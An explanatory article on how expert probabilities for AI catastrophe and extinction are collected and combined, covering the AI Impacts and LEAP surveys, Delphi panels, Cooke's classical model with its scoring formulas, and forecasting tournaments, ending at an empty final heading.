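# Structured expert elicitation for estimating AI risk probabilities

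## Asking experts for a probability: the question and the sample

Structured expert elicitation collects probabilities from people by a fixed, documented method when there is too little data to calculate them. The procedures used for AI risk include large surveys of AI researchers, small panels whose members revise their answers over several rounds, schemes that weight experts by their performance on test questions, and forecasting tournaments. Each aims to turn what informed people believe into a number that others can inspect and dispute.

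The alternative is to use numbers that individuals volunteer. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. News outlets around the world reported the estimate, in stories such as The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates from other prominent people. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, said 99.99%, Elon Musk said around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10% to 20%, but added that anybody who estimates such a thing is making a wild guess. People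 also mean different things by "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Nobody can check these figures against a frequency, as an insurer can with house fires, because human extinction has no past cases to count. Hubinger and the others gave subjective probabilities, which are statements of how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The usual test is calibration: about one in ten of the things to which a person gives 10% should happen. That test takes many forecasts, and a single one tells us almost nothing. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened. If humanity survives, the first forecaster had given that outcome 90% and the second 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second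 by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1.

Hinton's objection still applies to a panel, since each answer is a guess. But a panel's organiser picks people by a stated rule before seeing their answers, asks them all the same question in the same few weeks, and publishes the spread, whereas newspapers hear from whoever speaks up. Combining many answers into one, called aggregation, also cancels some error, because one person's random overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It does not remove errors that the whole panel shares. The choice of average also matters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

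An elicitation has six steps. The organiser defines the event precisely enough that two strangers would later agree on whether it had happened, then chooses the experts. The experts give their probabilities, either alone or after seeing one another's reasons. The organiser combines the answers and, if the events resolve in time, scores them. Finally, someone uses the result, such as a regulator deciding how much risk to tolerate. Mistakes in the first two steps affect all the rest, because no averaging formula can fix a vague question or an unbalanced panel.

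### Defining the event

A change in the event's definition can move an answer from likely to remote even if the experts' views stay the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a clear example from the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys launched by the Institute in June 2025. LEAP's early waves surveyed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. They also included 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists give numbers and explain them in writing.

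Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In the same wave, the Institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive at its start within five years. For this question it asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens first. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were as follows.

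| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel, in the same three weeks, put the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 at 62% or at roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the severity threshold, which is how much harm counts as a disaster. A journalist could report either figure as "the experts' estimate of AI disaster" without misquoting the panel.

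The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the two scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Someone who imagines rapid progress by 2030 also imagines the investment, rivalry between companies and other conditions that would have caused it, and some of the added risk may come from those conditions. The Institute claims only to partially identify the additional risk.

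"Caused by AI" also needs a definition. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The Institute computed the share of catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The written reasons show that part of the disagreement was over which catastrophes to attribute to AI, so two forecasters who expected the same pandemic could classify it differently. Some thought AI would be so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine, while others counted older dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

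However, a precisely worded question can exclude events that readers would expect it to cover. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a median 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, although most readers of the forecast would probably have called it a government restricting an AI model.

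The Institute has also misreported the answers to one of its own questions. In an early wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each one as the best match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the first LEAP report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the expected share of panelists who choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario, and the second can't be calculated from the first alone. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be nearly certain that she will win. The survey answer also doesn't show how confident a panelist is, since someone who is 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will pick a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. Readers pointed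 out the error in November 2025, and the Institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

### The AI Impacts survey of researchers

Most public claims about what "AI researchers" believe go back to a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which ran rounds in 2016, 2022 and October 2023. The 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues published in a journal two years later, is the most thoroughly documented. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still lists those results as "coming soon", and the 2023 figures appear to be the latest in print. Those figures are now dated, because the respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

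The team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of those addresses could not be delivered. The team received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses. In a pilot, it had offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

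Each participant then saw a random selection of questions. On extinction there were three versions:

- the probability that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
- the probability of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI systems;
- the first question again, with a limit of 100 years.

The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. The higher second median is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end in extinction, and extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. The likely explanation is that people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%, and a small change in the answers can move it from one to the other. The median doubled between the first and second groups, but the share of respondents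 who gave 10% or more only rose from 47% to 51%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Wording affected the forecast dates far more. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable in the same sense, the year was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events should lie close together. The answer format also mattered, even for the same milestone. The first milestone was 17 years away when participants gave the number of years until it had a 50% chance of happening, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence that even the aggregate answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide. The extinction answers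 varied much less between versions of the question, but those versions were also much more alike.

### Who did not reply, and what the rest meant

Because 85% of the sample did not respond, people who fear AI may have been overrepresented among those who did. Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents using public data. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women replied at about 66% of the base rate, authors with over 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. These differences seem unlikely to have inflated the risk figures by much. Seniority made little difference to the answers, and respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia, the underrepresented region, gave a higher median on extinction (10%) than those from Europe or North America. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few could have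 quit because of the questions about AI risk.

In the most telling check, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the headline figure did not come from people already worried about AI.

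This removes one kind of bias but leaves another. Researchers who think long-range questions about AI are silly may delete the invitation, and analysing the replies cannot detect them. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 for their reasons, only 12 answered, and two of them cited wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. On the general question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 42% gave less. The median for the whole invited population would drop below 5% if about 51% of the non-respondents would have given less than 5%, which is only nine percentage points more than among respondents. How far below 5% it would fall is unknown. The survey is therefore better evidence that a large share of AI researchers see a chance of several per cent than that the median is 5%.

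A second complaint is that the question itself suggests the risk to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made this complaint about the AI Impacts framing. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London ran their own survey without asking for probabilities, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 AI preprint authors and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 free-text answers by hand into 51 categories. Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

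AI Impacts has criticised the survey's method and gives its response rate as 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure is the share of people on the mailing list who started the survey (7,595), and the lower is the share whose responses the team analysed (4,260, or 4.3%). Both rates are well below that of AI Impacts' own survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues offered respondents no payment.

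But even with a better response rate, the two results would not contradict each other, because the questions measure different things. A researcher can consistently think extinction 5% likely and worry most about misinformation, which is nearer and far more probable. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have thought much the same. Of those who rated a list of scenarios, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other item. The 3.4% is also not as small as it sounds, because even the top category has under 11%, and separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) cover related fears. The London survey does refute the picture of a profession preoccupied with extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the answers are valued for their insight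 into current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. That is a fair aim, but it means the survey does not provide a probability.

The third doubt is whether people who answer "5%" mean it literally. Those with little practice in small probabilities may write it when they mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In an experiment published in 2023 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), Karger and colleagues showed college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the ordinary question. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

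AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels they must enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. It is also hard to believe that the many respondents who gave 10% or 50% meant something minuscule. As far as AI Impacts knows, the effect has been found only once, and among lay people. Finally, if practice with small probabilities lowered estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers than the rest, but their median was higher, at 9%.

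The first two replies make it very unlikely that the researchers' median conceals a one-in-a-million belief.

They are less effective against a milder version of the doubt, in which experts who answer 5% believe 1% or 0.5%. The experiment doesn't settle this either, because, as AI Impacts describes it, the examples and the answer format changed together. A list of very rare events may pull answers down, just as a percentage box pulls them up. LEAP's experts were at least willing to go below 1%, since they gave 0.08% for 2030. Asking AI researchers the "1 in X" version would be cheap, and we would learn more from it than from further argument.

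### Who counts as an expert

The kind of expert the Institute asked made little difference in LEAP's first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Selecting experts by their concern about the risk matters more. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

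That median is five times the one AI Impacts got for a 100-year horizon. Some of the gap may come from the question, which covered every cause and not only AI, and from the two and a half years between the surveys. The word "disempowerment" also affected the answers. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another did not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands over to successors that keep many of its values. But the most likely reason for the gap is the guest list, because people who think the danger is remote seldom work on reducing it or get invited to a summit about it.

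The 25% may still be right. Those at the summit have spent longer on the question than almost anyone, and in most subjects we would give that some weight. Grace and colleagues faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because their figure was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had not. They note that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it because they are already worried. To separate these two effects, someone would have to ask the same researchers before and after they studied the arguments.

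## Combining a panel's answers: the Delphi method and Cooke's classical model

Members of a Delphi panel estimate a probability, read one another's reasons without knowing who wrote them, and estimate again. The organiser hopes that the better arguments will persuade people and make the final estimates more accurate than the first. Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s, does not depend on experts changing their minds. The analyst tests each expert on questions whose answers the analyst can check, and gives more weight to those who do well.

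### Revising in rounds

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation. They first asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel of four economists, a vulnerability specialist, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer gave initial estimates ranging from 50 to 5,000. After more questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

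*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. Everyone first answers alone. The organiser sends back a summary that includes the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. Anyone outside that range can revise their estimate or defend it. The organiser passes on the arguments without names, and everyone estimates again. The result is a statistic of the final answers, such as the median, so the panel doesn't have to agree.

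Anonymity keeps panelists from deferring to whoever talks most or has the most authority, as people often do in meetings. On an AI panel, a doctoral student can contradict a famous professor without either knowing who the other is.

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that the spread of opinion usually shrank with each round, but experts can agree on a wrong answer. In the bomb study, the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about two, and nobody could check whether the right number lay between them. Because only dissenters have to justify their answers, a busy expert with an unusual but correct view may find it easier to move to the middle. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, judged the conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended more rigorous questionnaires instead.

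The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research the question and answer it privately. A facilitator then shows them the anonymous answers and leads a discussion, in which they compare evidence and find out whether they have read the question in the same way. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines those. For every quantity, the experts answer four questions:

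1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

People who start from a best guess tend to stay close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce this overconfidence, and AI risk modellers have adopted the four questions for that reason, for example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The fourth answer, the expert's confidence that the range contains the true value, lets the analyst convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert expects between 10 and 40 serious AI incidents next year, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives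 5 to 50. The fourth question makes less sense when the quantity is itself the probability of a single event, because nobody can observe the true probability and check whether it fell inside the range.

### The MIT and Queensland Delphi

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi study on 24 risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications. The team invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panelists came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks.

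In September, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk on which they claimed expertise. They answered for two scenarios covering the next five years: business as usual, in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and pragmatic mitigations, in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. In October and again in November, the experts saw the panel's answers and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts (79%).

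"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Four of those with the highest expected severity were:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
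|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that are good at things like deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Even with mitigations, no risk fell below 5%.

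These numbers are far higher than most estimates of extinction risk, and much of the difference comes from the threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The financial threshold is lower still, because treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000, while US regulators usually value a life saved at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. We can't tell from a 20% estimate alone whether the expert was thinking mainly of an expensive cyberattack or mainly of a pandemic.

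The mitigation scenario is also vague, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing regime. The team kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. The drop from 21.5% to 12% shows that the panel expects sensible precautions to help a lot, but a government can't use that result to choose between policies.

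Since experts rated only risks in their own fields, each risk had a different panel, with between 34 and 163 members. The smallest panel rated environmental harm, which ties for first place under mitigations at 12%. People may specialise in a danger because it worries them, as with the guests at the existential security summit. But specialists aren't always the more worried group. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. This is only weak evidence, because the two questions differ.

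The published probabilities are means, not medians. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20%, a figure that none of them believes. The 95% interval doesn't show how far apart the experts are, because it describes how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. Saeri and colleagues also found that the panel still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe after three rounds.

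Finally, the team didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of these catastrophes will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that probability would be 85%. If they were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. The risks certainly overlap, since an AI that helps someone build a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Asking the panel for this probability directly would have narrowed the range considerably.

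### Weighting experts by their test results

The MIT and Queensland team counted every expert in a field equally, which is risky if some answer carelessly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi study in which one expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a number three times lower, and another gave identical estimates for tasks of different difficulty. Cooke's model is designed to identify such experts and give their answers less weight.

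The analyst mixes the questions of interest with seed questions from the same field. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). For each question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answer should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

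After N seed questions, the analyst works out the share s of true answers that landed in each bin. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the calibration score as

C = Pr( χ²₃ ≥ 2N · Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ) )

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The sum is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge. C is a p-value: roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

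An expert could earn a high C with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an information score:

I = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/rᵢₖ)

Here r is the share of the full range that bin k takes up on question i. The full range covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, plus 10% on each side. Spreading probability evenly over the full range scores zero, and giving narrower ranges scores higher. In *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*, Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021) report scores between 0.25 and 3.81 in studies from before 2006, with half of them above 1.47.

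An expert's weight is C × I, or zero if C is below a cutoff. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives this average the best score on the seed questions, scoring it as if it were another expert.

In an invented example, two experts answer 20 seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in Expert A's four bins, matching the expected counts exactly, so the statistic is 0 and C = 1. They fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 in Expert B's bins, with half outside B's 90% ranges, so the statistic is about 20.4 and C is about 0.00014. B's ranges are much narrower, with an information score of 2.0 against A's 0.8. But multiplying C by the information score gives weights of 0.8 for A and 0.00028 for B before rescaling, so A gets over 99.9% of the total.

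If B's replacement gives ranges just as narrow but has answers that fall 2, 8, 8 and 2, the new expert's C is 0.62, the product is 1.24, and A's share drops to 39%. Calibration scores differ by orders of magnitude between good and bad experts, so they determine which experts get any weight. Among those who do, narrow ranges can make up for a few misses.

The result also depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' quantiles or their distributions. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps substantial probability on both original ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that on the ground-beef question, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their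 combined distribution was close to the true value of 200.

### Do the weights improve the answer?

The case for testing experts is strong because most of them fail. When Calleo rescored 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. Researchers disagree more about whether weighting experts by their test scores improves on a plain average.

In an early comparison across 45 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this test reused the seed questions that had set the weights and scored the results with the weighting formula itself. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had already addressed the first objection. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on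 the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did so in 42.

The second half still holds, because the winner had the higher product of calibration and information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted average was less well calibrated than the equal-weighted one, with a mean score of 0.43 against 0.54, but it won because its ranges were narrower. Cooke and colleagues consider the narrower ranges worth the loss in calibration, and for many engineering problems they probably are. For AI risk, where an overconfident panel would be dangerous, narrower ranges are a weaker reason to prefer performance weighting.

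Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the combined medians came to the truth, which is a different test from the one that sets the weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of performance weighting and 1.46 times that of averaging their whole distributions equally. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the whole distributions. Weighting those distributions equally gave a typical error about 13% larger than weighting them by performance.

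Critics got less favourable results by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the others. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Cooke replies that this test is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed on each side equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, and the forecast for tails drops to 32%. The tester then scores that forecast against the removed tail.

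The bias is real, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues tried every set of 13 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight on at least one set, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe have argued that ten seed questions are too few to establish calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites their calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements.

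Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Some experts really are better calibrated, even if a short test measures this crudely. This supports using performance weights, but not giving nearly all the weight to one or two people, which the optimised cutoff tends to do. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without a cutoff clearly beat equal weights on new questions, while the optimised version gained little or nothing.

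### Seed questions for AI

Cooke's model works best for quantities that somebody could eventually measure. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, experts estimated price changes for different foods. "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2050?" has no quantiles because the answer is yes or no. An analyst could ask for the number of deaths instead, but a catastrophic death toll would lie far above most experts' 95% quantiles, where the model provides almost no information. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see only one true answer above their 95% quantiles, which is too few to show whether their 1-in-1,000 estimates are any good.

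The model can even rule out the catastrophe because of how it sets the range of possible values. If the experts' quantiles for AI-caused deaths run from 0 to 50,000, the full range ends at 55,000, and the combined distribution gives a million deaths a probability of zero, even if several experts privately put that probability at 2%. Asking for a 99.9% quantile would solve this problem, but checking those answers would take thousands of seed questions.

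Cooke's model could still be useful for the measurable inputs to a risk estimate, such as how much an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success. Seed questions could cover a new AI model's score on an unpublished hacking test, the number of incidents that a public database will record next quarter, or the result of a laboratory trial that is complete but not yet published. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that existing forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk but could be adapted to do so.

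The seeds would also have to be varied. Cooke's formula assumes that they are independent, but one unexpectedly strong model could raise a dozen benchmark scores at once, and a good forecaster would seem to have made a dozen separate errors. Calleo found that in simulations with strongly related seeds, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Adding more seeds of the same kind doesn't solve this, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them counts for no more than about 15 independent seeds.

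No completed study appears to have applied Cooke's model to AI risk. Of the studies Calleo reanalysed, the one on political violence may be the most similar, since it also concerns rare harms that people cause deliberately. All 15 experts who answered every seed question scored below 0.001, and the standard method gave one of them 98.2% of the weight. Correcting for related seed questions, which reduced the 21 questions to the equivalent of about 11, raised the scores but left the panel poorly calibrated.

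## Scoring forecasts: tournaments and their track record

A forecasting tournament scores forecasts of the events of interest directly, whereas Cooke's model scores experts on test questions and assumes that their skill carries over. Many people forecast the same events, and once the outcomes are known, the most accurate forecasters win money or a reputation. This works well for questions that resolve within a year or two, but for outcomes in 2100, organisers have had to look for other ways to score forecasts.

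### Rewarding honest probabilities

A tournament needs a scoring rule under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that an AI company will delay its next model scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it doesn't.

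If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening, reporting 10% gives her an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 0% to look decisive would give her 0.10, and saying 30% would give her 0.13. Lower scores are better, and no forecast has an expected score below 0.09. Reporting her true belief is also the best choice for any other probability, which is why statisticians call the rule "proper". A rule that used the absolute error instead of its square would be improper. Her expected score would be 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%, so she would do best to report every small risk as 0%.

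Even a proper scoring rule can give weak incentives for very small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% but writes 0.1% worsens their expected Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, separates the two answers better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 4.6 and a forecast of 0.1% receives 6.9.

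Scoring rules don't help with forecasts of extinction by 2100, because most of today's forecasters will be dead by then even if humanity survives. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that a government needs the answer while it can still act on it.

Reciprocal scoring, a proposed method, rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. The organiser randomly splits accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median. The penalty is the square of the error in percentage points. Suppose Team B's median probability of AI extinction by 2100 is 2%. A member of Team A who predicted 3% gets a penalty of 1² = 1, while a colleague who predicted 10% gets 8² = 64. Both learn their scores within days. If everyone expects the other team to study the question carefully, each forecaster's best prediction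 of its median should be their own best estimate of the truth.

But suppose the colleague has good reasons for 10% and knows that Team B hasn't thought of them. She scores better by predicting Team B's answer of 2%, so the scheme rewards her for predicting a mistake. Two teams could also coordinate on an obvious round number without doing any work. Karger and his co-authors recognise this second problem and want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They also suggest asking each forecaster for her own estimate as well as her prediction of the other team's. The colleague could then record her 10%, but the scheme still wouldn't reward her if it was right.

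In earlier work, Karger and colleagues found that skill at predicting other forecasters was highly correlated with ordinary accuracy on short-run questions. Nobody can check yet whether this holds for forecasts over 80 years, for which reciprocal scoring would be most useful.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both kinds of scoring in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although a forum post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute reverses the last two numbers. The participants answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would resolve within two years, and others only in 2100.

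The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the Institute mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each mixed team saw another team's forecasts and reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, there were bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted others' forecasts. As in LEAP, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity. The medians for AI were:

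| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so the disagreement isn't only about AI. Recruitment may explain part of the disagreement. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat.

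Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak support for the sceptics, because superforecasters made up more than half of the participants. Someone with an unusually high estimate who assumed that others broadly agreed would have scored badly on this measure even if the estimate was correct.

### Why the debate changed few minds

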